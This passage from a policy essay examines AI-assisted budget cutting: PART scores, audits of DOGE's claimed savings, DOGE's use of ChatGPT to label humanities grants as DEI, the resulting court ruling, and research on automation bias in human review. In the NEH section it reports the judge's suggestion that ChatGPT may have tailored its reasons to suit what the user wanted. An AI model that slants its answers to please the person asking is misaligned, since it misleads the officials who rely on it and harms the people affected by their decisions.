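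Political resistance can be read as a defect or as the purpose of a budget, and each reading fits some cases. If a mobile clinic can treat the same patients for less, and the old clinic's landlord persuades the council to reject it, politics has overridden good analysis. But the choice between health and roads has no correct answer for politicians to reject, and Gorham conceded the same about health and education. Since the largest sums in a budget depend on choices of that kind, the second reading better explains why the totals hardly moved.

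### A score for every program

Researchers can measure how much analysis affected funding under a later reform, the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART). President George W. Bush's administration used PART from 2002 to 2008 to score federal programs from 0 to 100. OMB's examiners and the agencies answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each program, and more senior OMB officials settled disagreements. Results counted for half the score, the clarity of the program's purpose and design for 20 percent, its management for 20 percent and its planning for 10 percent. PART was the closest precedent for an AI screening tool because it assessed each program separately using standard questions.

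*Does Performance Budgeting Work?* (Gilmour and Lewis, 2006) compares the scores of 234 programs with the budget changes the president proposed for fiscal 2004. In the simplest models, a program that scored 33.6 points higher than another had a proposed budget change 2.7 to 4.0 percentage points higher. For a $100 million program, that difference is about $3 million to $4 million. One of those models, which used only the score and the program's department, explained about 4 percent of the variation in proposed budget changes.

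The scores may also have reflected politics. Programs begun under Democratic presidents scored about 5.5 points lower than those begun under Republicans, either because OMB's Republican leadership disliked them or because their results were harder to measure. Gilmour and Lewis tried to separate merit from politics by using features such as whether a political appointee ran the program, which should affect its budget only through its score. The estimated effect of each point of score then fell from 0.11 to −0.07 percentage points of budget. But the new estimate had a standard error of 0.17, so its margin of error easily includes the original one, and the result is only weak evidence that merit had no effect.

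When the two researchers divided the sample, higher scores were associated with more money only in departments that Republicans had traditionally disliked or wanted to abolish, such as Labor and Education. The administration may have used the scores mainly to choose among programs it did not favor. But in the proposals for fiscal 2005, Gilmour and Lewis (2005), in *Assessing Performance Budgeting at OMB*, found no reliable difference between the two groups of departments in how scores related to funding. A score ten points higher was associated with 4 to 5 percent more money, a larger effect than in the previous year. Programs whose scores rose between the two years also did better in the budget, which is harder to explain by politics because a program's politics seldom change in a year.

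For the 176 programs that OMB scored for the first time that year, the purpose and design score strongly affected the proposed budget, while the results score, which made up half of the total, had no effect. OMB had judged that 41 percent of these programs lacked adequate measures of their results, but a well-written account of the program's purpose was available for nearly all of them. A language model that reads program descriptions would work from much the same material.

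Scores also mattered less for programs with budgets above $500 million, which tend to have long histories and strong constituencies. A score alone could be a poor guide to what the president proposed for a program. Of two programs that each scored 15 points, he proposed 16 percent more for compensation to disabled veterans, which the government owes by law to anyone who qualifies, and proposed ending the other, which helped states pay for jailing immigrants who had committed crimes.

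All these figures concern the president's proposals, which Congress could ignore. Gilmour and Lewis report that in July 2003 the appropriations committees' staff showed little knowledge of PART or interest in it. OMB had trouble persuading the committees that the scores were more than a cover for the administration's preferences. Wang and Biedermann (2012), in *PART*, examined more than 1,000 of the ratings published from 2004 to 2008 and found a positive but not statistically significant effect on budgets.

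The committees' suspicion was reasonable, because OMB wrote the questions, helped answer them and settled the disputes. Legislators would have the same reason to distrust an AI score if the president's staff chose the model and wrote the prompt. A more accurate model would not remove that suspicion unless the committees could change the questions and run the tool themselves.

### What DOGE claimed and what auditors found

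DOGE, the cost-cutting unit behind the Veterans Affairs tool, worked with agencies to cancel contracts, grants and leases for which Congress had already provided money. Unlike PART, this approach did not depend on persuading Congress to give a program less money the next year. From February 2025, DOGE listed the cancellations on a web page called the Wall of Receipts.

GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) is an audit of that page. By July 2026 the page claimed savings of $110 billion from contracts, grants and leases, and $215 billion if other categories are included. DOGE did not respond to the auditors, so they compared its list with federal procurement records. The $61 billion that DOGE claimed for contracts breaks down as follows:

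| What the procurement records show | Savings claimed ($bn) |
|---|---|
| The agency ended all or part of the contract | 26.4 |
| The agency took no action to end the contract | 27.4 |
| DOGE gave too little information to identify the contract | 7.2 |

Even the first row overstates what the government saved. DOGE said it calculated savings by taking the most the government could spend on a contract, including optional future work, and subtracting what the agency had committed so far. Suppose a contract allows up to $100 million of work over ten years, and the agency has committed $30 million. Canceling it would count as saving $70 million, even if the agency had never intended to order more than another $10 million. The calculation also left out the cost of settling with the contractor. GAO could confirm DOGE's use of this method for only $16.8 billion of the claimed savings.

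GAO examined 21 contracts at the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services in detail. DOGE had claimed $7.5 billion in savings on them, according to The Preamble, a newsletter. GAO found that the agencies had taken back $77.8 million, or about 1 percent of that. About $50 million of the money taken back came from a COVID-19 testing contract on which DOGE had claimed no savings. The sample was too small to represent the whole list, and two contracts accounted for $5.7 billion of the claims. Agencies had also lowered the maximum value of some contracts, which may prevent spending later.

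An earlier Politico analysis, reported by Gizmodo, reached a similar result. It found about $1.4 billion in actual savings, about 4 percent of the $32.7 billion in claims it could check. The two estimates used different contracts and methods, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the actual savings were a small fraction of those claimed.

### What happened to total spending

Federal spending rose from $6.735 trillion in fiscal 2024 to $7.010 trillion in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026) reports that spending reached a record $7.40 trillion in fiscal 2026. Debt-service costs grew by $144 billion that year, more than DOGE claimed to have saved on contracts, grants and leases since it began.

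These totals are weak evidence of whether DOGE's cuts were real, for the same reason that rising spending was weak evidence about PPBS. In fiscal 2025, after adjusting for payments that shifted between years, spending rose by $203 billion. Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid rose by $249 billion and interest by $79 billion, so everything else together fell by about $125 billion. But the Department of Education's spending alone fell by $233 billion, mostly because of changes in the estimated cost of student loans. A few billion dollars saved on contracts would not be noticeable next to changes that large.

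Agencies' commitments to contracts and grants are a better comparison, because DOGE worked on those directly. GAO's figures show that contract commitments rose almost 5 percent, from $756 billion in fiscal 2024 to $793 billion in fiscal 2025, and grants rose almost 3 percent. Nearly four months of fiscal 2025 had passed before DOGE existed, and the increases might have been larger without it. Still, they are consistent with GAO's finding that some agencies moved canceled work to other contracts.

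When an agency takes money back from a contract, it can often spend that money on something else. The Treasury saves nothing unless the money expires unspent or Congress cancels it. A cut that officials consider finished may therefore only have moved money within the agency, much as a reranking under ZBB could.

### What the software did and what people decided

DOGE's overall record can't show how well AI budget tools work, because much of what it did required no AI. President Trump ordered agencies to review their spending with their DOGE teams, and under federal rules a contracting officer must give written notice to end a contract for the government's convenience. GAO's audit covers the savings DOGE claimed, but it does not separate cancellations that software suggested from those that people chose for other reasons.

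The known cases suggest that software helped choose the items within a policy people had already set. At Veterans Affairs, the first cancellations and the president's deadline both came before the tool. The contract actions the department ended, for whatever reason, totaled $1.1 billion, about 1 percent of the savings DOGE claimed across the government.

DOGE's stated method would have overstated savings even if someone had applied it perfectly by hand, so AI was not the main cause of the false savings figures either. A department that gave the same formula to the best available model would still overstate its savings.

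### Whether speed avoids resistance

In ordinary budgeting, opponents of a cut usually object before it happens, in OMB appeals, committee hearings and private negotiations. An official who cancels a contract midyear can skip these steps. The resistance may then come afterwards, in courts and in Congress. This has partly happened since 2025, though much of the early resistance came from inside the executive branch.

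DOGE's lease terminations are the clearest case of cuts being reversed. At the end of March 2025, DOGE listed 679 leases as terminated, with savings of about $400 million. By January 2026 it had removed 415 of these, or 61 percent, from the list because the government was no longer considering ending them. Of the 264 that remained, 108 were already on their way to termination before DOGE existed. At Veterans Affairs, too, most of the contract actions under review were kept or restored.

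Agencies also found ways to continue work after cutting the contract for it. The Air Force, for example, cut a financial-management contract by more than $28 million, and DOGE claimed the savings. Officials then extended the contract by six months and gave the same company a new $27.4 million contract, without competition, to finish the same work. A senior official told GAO that this approach can raise costs, because the government loses the prices it had negotiated. The Air Force still needed the work, and nobody had decided that it should stop, so it would be unfair to call this mere inertia.

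Congress approved some of the cuts. A 1974 law requires a president who wants to cancel appropriated money to ask Congress to do it. The Rescissions Act of 2025, which Trump signed in July, canceled about $9 billion, roughly $8 billion of it for foreign aid and $1.1 billion for public broadcasting. That is about 0.1 percent of federal spending. Few voters benefit directly from foreign aid, so the result fits the view that constituencies protect programs. Senators also removed a proposed $400 million cut to a program against HIV, which suggests that some of them judged the items separately.

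Larger proposals did worse. For fiscal 2026, the president asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation by more than half and the National Institutes of Health by about 40 percent. Congress's spending laws of early 2026 cut the foundation by about 3 percent and gave the institutes a small increase. Davis and colleagues' rule that last year's figure is the best guide to this year's would have predicted both results better than the president's budget did.

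Courts have been a less reliable obstacle. In August 2025, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, the Supreme Court let the agency cancel research grants while the case continued, and said claims over the grant money probably belonged in a different court. In September it let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion of foreign aid that was due to expire within days. The dispute over the humanities grants that officials had sorted with a chatbot also reached a federal judge.

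So resistance often moved to a later stage, but it also became harder. In ordinary budgeting a cut needs a majority in both chambers, and opponents can win by preventing a vote. Once the executive has stopped the money, opponents have to act to restore it. They can sue, which takes months, or pass a new law. If the president vetoes the bill, they need two-thirds of both chambers, so 34 senators are enough to protect the cut. The grant holder may have dismissed its staff before either approach succeeds.

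This gives the executive a reason to act quickly even if it expects to lose many of the disputes. Suppose officials ask Congress to cut 100 programs and it agrees to cut 10. If they instead cancel all 100 at once and later have to restore 70, they still keep 30 cuts, and the restored programs may have lost months of work. A high rate of reversal therefore doesn't prove that acting quickly failed to achieve what the executive wanted. It may still harm everyone else, because the reversed cuts include mistakes that earlier discussion might have prevented.

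AI weakens none of the four reasons to resist a cut. It can help officials produce a list of cuts faster, which makes it easier to act before opponents have organized. Reformers have some reason to avoid giving advance notice, because it would give constituencies time to defend a wasteful contract, but it would also bring in people who know what the contract does. DOGE at first marked for termination a contract for computer support at more than 700 military medical facilities. After defense officials met with DOGE and explained the work, DOGE agreed to leave the contract alone. More than a year later, the Wall of Receipts still listed the contract as a saving of $1.7 billion.

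## Carrying out recommendations that no one has examined

The military's medical facilities kept their computer support because somebody explained the contract before the termination took effect. PPBS and ZBB left plenty of time for such explanations because a study or a ranked list was only a proposal. Officials and Congress could ignore it before any program lost money, and they mostly did. This disappointed the reformers, but it also meant that bad analysis did little damage. The Department of Agriculture's rushed 1962 review, for instance, wasted a great deal of work but harmed hardly any programs.

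Budget analysts in the 1960s and 1970s had no power to act on their own advice, so the failures of PPBS and zero-based budgeting did not come from carrying out recommendations before any accountable official had judged the reasons for them. A screening tool can now produce a list of cuts within hours, and officials who also control the termination notices can act on it the same day.

### What the slow process protected

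Suppose analysts propose 1,000 cuts, of which 840 are sensible and 160 are mistakes. Each reviewer approves 80 percent of the sensible cuts and half of the mistakes. The table shows how many cuts go through, depending on how many reviewers must approve each one in turn.

| Reviewers | Sensible cuts carried out | Mistaken cuts carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 344 | 10 |
| One | 672 | 80 |
| None | 840 | 160 |

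Going from four reviewers to one adds 328 sensible cuts and 70 mistaken ones. That is worthwhile unless a mistaken cut does more than about 4.7 times as much harm as a sensible cut does good. Removing the last reviewer adds only 168 sensible cuts and another 80 mistaken ones, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from a mistaken cut is less than 2.1 times the good from a sensible one. Reformers who complain about layers of approval may therefore be right that three of the four reviewers should go, even if the last should stay.

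The calculation assumes that the reviewers judge independently. A second reviewer who approves whatever the first approved adds no protection, and neither does a reviewer who approves whatever the software recommends.

### How DOGE chose the humanities grants

The best-documented case of carrying out unexamined recommendations took place at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that supports scholars, writers, museums and archives. Over three days in April 2025, DOGE staff canceled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Grant holders sued, and officials had to hand over emails and spreadsheets and testify under oath. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), written by the judge who decided the case, gives the fullest account. *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), from the American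 Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), a federation of scholarly associations and one of the plaintiffs, adds some of the numbers. It is one side's document, but it cites the same evidence, and the judge relied on much of it.

An application to the endowment normally goes to a panel of outside experts, then to the staff, then to a council of 26 private citizens, and finally to the chair. Chairs have followed the council's advice more than 90 percent of the time. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could remember only a couple of canceled grants. In the examples he recalled, the recipient had broken the grant's terms.

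In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end spending on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The endowment's staff then rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as having a high, medium or low connection to DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology", or marked it "N/A" if they saw none.

Two members of DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, first met the endowment's leaders on March 12. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government before that year or had any background in the humanities. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot", and had sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent the acting chair, Michael McDonald, a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years with about $322 million still unspent.

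Fox then used ChatGPT on the 1,162 grants that the staff had marked "N/A". For each one, he pasted in the short description from the staff's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for an answer of fewer than 120 characters that began with yes or no and included an explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications or the experts' reviews of them.

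Almost anything in the humanities relates "at all" to some group or culture, so the question set a very low bar. These are some of the grants that got a "yes":

| Grant | ChatGPT's reason, in brief |
|---|---|
| Edition of all surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | Helps people understand Roman history and law |
| Digital copies of Boston Pops concert broadcasts, 1958–1979 | Shares cultural heritage |
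| Repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | Celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| History of how plastics makers changed city building codes | Shows the industry's influence on officials |
| Documentary on the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black citizens | Covers an event that affected Black civil rights |

ChatGPT's answer was yes for discussions of Chinese American veterans' service but no for a program in which veterans and other West Texans would read war literature.

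The question was broad enough to explain most of the strange answers. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred what Fox wanted and tailored its reasons to suit him. That is possible, but ChatGPT also answered "no" for roughly 400 grants.

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings, counting every grant the staff had flagged as DEI, and got a list of 1,057 grants. A column headed "DEI Rationale" contained either a note that the staff had found the connection or ChatGPT's sentence, copied word for word. He and Cavanaugh also reviewed the roughly 400 grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. According to ACLS, they presumed those grants were wasteful too unless the grants fit the new administration's priorities.

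McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written any of the reasons. On April 1 he wrote to Fox that wherever the stated reason showed no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding", and he acknowledged that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. Fox sent the termination notices from an email address outside the endowment, and DOGE staff typed McDonald's name at the bottom. DOGE kept about 40 grants, mostly for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. McDonald could not explain under oath why it had kept some grants and canceled similar ones.

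McDonald read some of the reasons and objected, but he could not stop the cancellations. Fox and Cavanaugh, who could have stopped them, apparently did not check the reasons. The judge noted that neither Fox nor the government could name a single grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. The two men also lacked time for a proper check. If they had spent every working hour between the first meeting and April 1 on the grants they canceled, they would have had about nine minutes for each.

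News reports have given 97 percent as both the share of grants that ChatGPT flagged and the share that DOGE ended. Only the second fits the court record. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists to cancel and spared about 40, so it ended 97 percent of them. ChatGPT must have flagged a smaller share, probably about two-thirds, since about 400 of the 1,162 grants it was asked about got a "no". Even if it had produced all 1,057 of the DEI labels, it would have flagged 91 percent, and staff produced some of those labels.

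### What the court decided

McMahon ruled for the grant holders on May 7, 2026, on three grounds. The first was that DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. Congress gave that power to the endowment's chair, who normally has to hear the council's advice before awarding a grant. The government argued, and McDonald testified, that he had made the final decision, but the judge found that his email and DOGE's conduct contradicted this. She also held that a president cannot use an executive order to give DOGE a power that Congress gave to someone else.

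The second ground was freedom of speech. The judge held that officials could not take back a grant because they disliked the views they saw in it, or punish recipients for an association with the previous administration. The government may choose what it says itself, but the endowment's grants pay for other people's scholarship. A new administration may still set lawful priorities for future grants.

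The third was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination by the government. Fox said the documentary about the Colfax Massacre counted as DEI because it focused "on a singular race". The judge found that DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected traits as reasons to cancel grants, without adequate justification.

The government argued that it had lawfully carried out the president's orders and reduced spending, that it need not pay for every kind of speech, and that disputes over grant money belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. It also suggested that any sorting by viewpoint was done by ChatGPT. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step".

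McMahon rejected this argument, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the classifications were the government's own. She compared the argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief with invented citations and blames the AI that wrote it.

The ruling does not forbid officials to use AI on grants. Fox would have lost on the same three grounds if he had read every description himself and applied the same test. The grant holders had also argued that canceling grants in bulk, without considering each one, was arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions. That claim bears most directly on carrying out unexamined recommendations, but the judge did not decide it, because the grant holders had already won on other grounds and recent Supreme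 Court orders had cast doubt on her power to hear it. The ruling therefore leaves open how carefully an agency head with legal authority and a lawful criterion must check a machine's advice.

The lawsuit also shows how long it can take to discover how officials made a decision. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. The judge ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more. She had ruled in 2025, before seeing the additional documents, that the grant holders were not yet likely to win on their claim that DOGE lacked authority.

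The final ruling came 13 months later. By then, Katalin Balog, a philosopher, had been required to take leave from teaching for a grant that covered 2025, and that year was over. Lee Jasperse had lost a fellowship that depended on the endowment's money. The ruling orders the government to withdraw the termination notices but does not order immediate payment.

The government appealed on July 6, 2026. ACLS (2026) told grant holders that they had until July 13 to file for reinstatement, and that the government still had to comply with the ruling during the appeal. The scholarly associations have a separate appeal over the endowment's closed offices and programs, which the ruling did not cover. ACLS (2026) reported that the court would hear arguments in that appeal on May 29.

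### Whether a human reviewer would catch the errors

The usual remedy is to have a person approve each recommendation before it takes effect. Veterans Affairs said it had done this with its contract tool, though some of its reviewers had very little time. Even with enough time, reviewers may defer to a machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it, which is called automation bias. They may also follow the advice when it fits what they already believe and discount it otherwise, which is called selective adherence.

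*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for automation bias and selective adherence. Participants made a hypothetical decision about which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, along with other evidence that could conflict with it. Some participants were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's. In the second, they followed the prediction more often when it matched stereotypes about the teacher's ethnic group, which is selective adherence, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

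The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not favor the algorithm either, and they showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made these officials careful. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm that discriminated against people with foreign backgrounds. If that explanation is right, officials can learn to resist biased advice, but they may do so only after serious harm has occurred, and their caution may fade over time.

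These experiments are good evidence that people do not trust a machine simply because it is a machine. They do not show that people trust either source the right amount, because a reviewer who accepted every recommendation from both sources would treat them the same.

There is also evidence that officials follow recommendations selectively. In *‘Just Like I Thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment. Explaining the system's reasoning did not increase their trust. This selectivity is reassuring if the officers' judgment is good, but it means the system mostly confirmed what they already thought.

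A reviewer may also fail to notice that a tool discriminates. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Its report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), found that they were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that did not. A reviewer who sees one application at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern that appears only across hundreds.

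Studies that plant errors in the advice measure more directly what a reviewer would miss. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI. The doctors could consult advice from ChatGPT on six written cases, and for half of the doctors the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six. Those doctors averaged 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, against 85 percent for those with error-free advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since the errors affected only half of the cases, the loss in those cases was probably closer to 28 points. The trial was small and concerned medicine, but unlike Fox and Cavanaugh, the doctors were experts working in their own field.

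Reviewers also accept more bad recommendations when disagreeing takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggestions that AI had made in a data-labeling task. Participants who had to correct each suggestion they marked as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to mark the error. Similarly, an examiner who can end a contract with one click but must write a page to keep it will probably end too many contracts. The study also found that people who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

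Real officials sometimes make little use of a machine's advice. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge deciding on bail saw a risk score based on the defendant's age and criminal record. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed nearly 1,900 cases and found that the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions to require cash bail. So a reviewer can err by ignoring good advice as well as by accepting bad advice.

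The evidence suggests that human review is a partial safeguard, and that how well it works depends on the reviewer's knowledge, time and motives. The reviewers in all of these experiments had no particular stake in the answer, but DOGE's staff wanted to find grants to cancel, and Fox believed that any grant about a specific minority group was DEI. He testified that ChatGPT had been right about the massacre documentary. If the same people had reviewed the grants more carefully, they might have spared the museum of metalwork that ChatGPT also flagged, but probably not the documentary.

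An agency can measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by adding known errors to the tool's list of recommended cancellations. Suppose it adds 50 contracts that everyone agrees are essential, each with a plausible reason to cancel it. If reviewers reject only 20 of these recommendations, they are probably missing more than half of the tool's real mistakes too, and the agency should not act on their approvals. The test takes little work, but officials have to run it before any cancellation notices go out, and someone other than the people who want the cuts has to see the results.

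### Whether the danger comes from AI

A skeptic could argue that AI had little to do with what happened at the endowment. Officials chose the criterion, Fox began with a keyword search that anyone could have run in the 1990s, and the endowment's staff had rated the grants by hand. The judge's reasoning supports this argument, since she held that the people who wrote the question were responsible for the classifications.

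The cancellation rates also indicate that most of the grants would probably have ended without ChatGPT. DOGE canceled all 1,057 grants with a DEI label, but it also canceled about 420 of the roughly 460 without one, or 91 percent. ChatGPT flagged perhaps 760 grants. If those would otherwise have been canceled at the same rate as the unlabeled ones, its answers caused about 70 cancellations out of more than 1,400. This is a rough estimate, and it assumes that DOGE would have been just as willing to cancel grants without a long list of supposed DEI grants to start from.

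The tool saved less time than one might expect. Reading the 1,162 short descriptions at three minutes each would have taken about 58 hours, so two people could have finished in a week. Speed matters more for a review as large as the one at Veterans Affairs.

ChatGPT also picked out grants that Fox's keywords, such as "tribal" and "gay," would probably have missed, including ones involving Roman laws and Boston Pops concerts. To find these with keywords, Fox would have had to think of more words. He only had to ask ChatGPT a vague question, and it found some connection in most of the descriptions.

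ChatGPT's most important contribution was to make the decisions look reviewed. The people who knew the grants had found no link to DEI in any of those 1,162. To overrule them by hand, Fox would have had to write hundreds of reasons himself or find someone willing to. ChatGPT wrote them all, and they appeared in the same spreadsheet column as the notes about the staff's findings. A keyword search would have shown only that a word appeared. A sentence that begins with "Yes" and gives a reason looks like the result of someone considering the grant, and McDonald had no way to know that it wasn't.

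The written reasons also helped undo the cancellations. McDonald could read them and object, and the judge quoted dozens of them as evidence of discrimination. DOGE left no record of individual reasons for the roughly 420 grants it canceled without a DEI label. An official who wants to avoid scrutiny might therefore do better to cancel every grant without explanation, which doesn't require AI.

The harm occurred because people who answered to nobody at the endowment could end a grant without the consent of the official Congress had put in charge. That arrangement would be dangerous even with a keyword search or a typed list. AI makes it more tempting because it removes the need for cooperative staff. Under PPBS and ZBB, staff had to write the analysis and could slow it down or refuse. The arrangement would have been far less dangerous if McDonald's objection of April 1 had been enough to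 hold back the notices.
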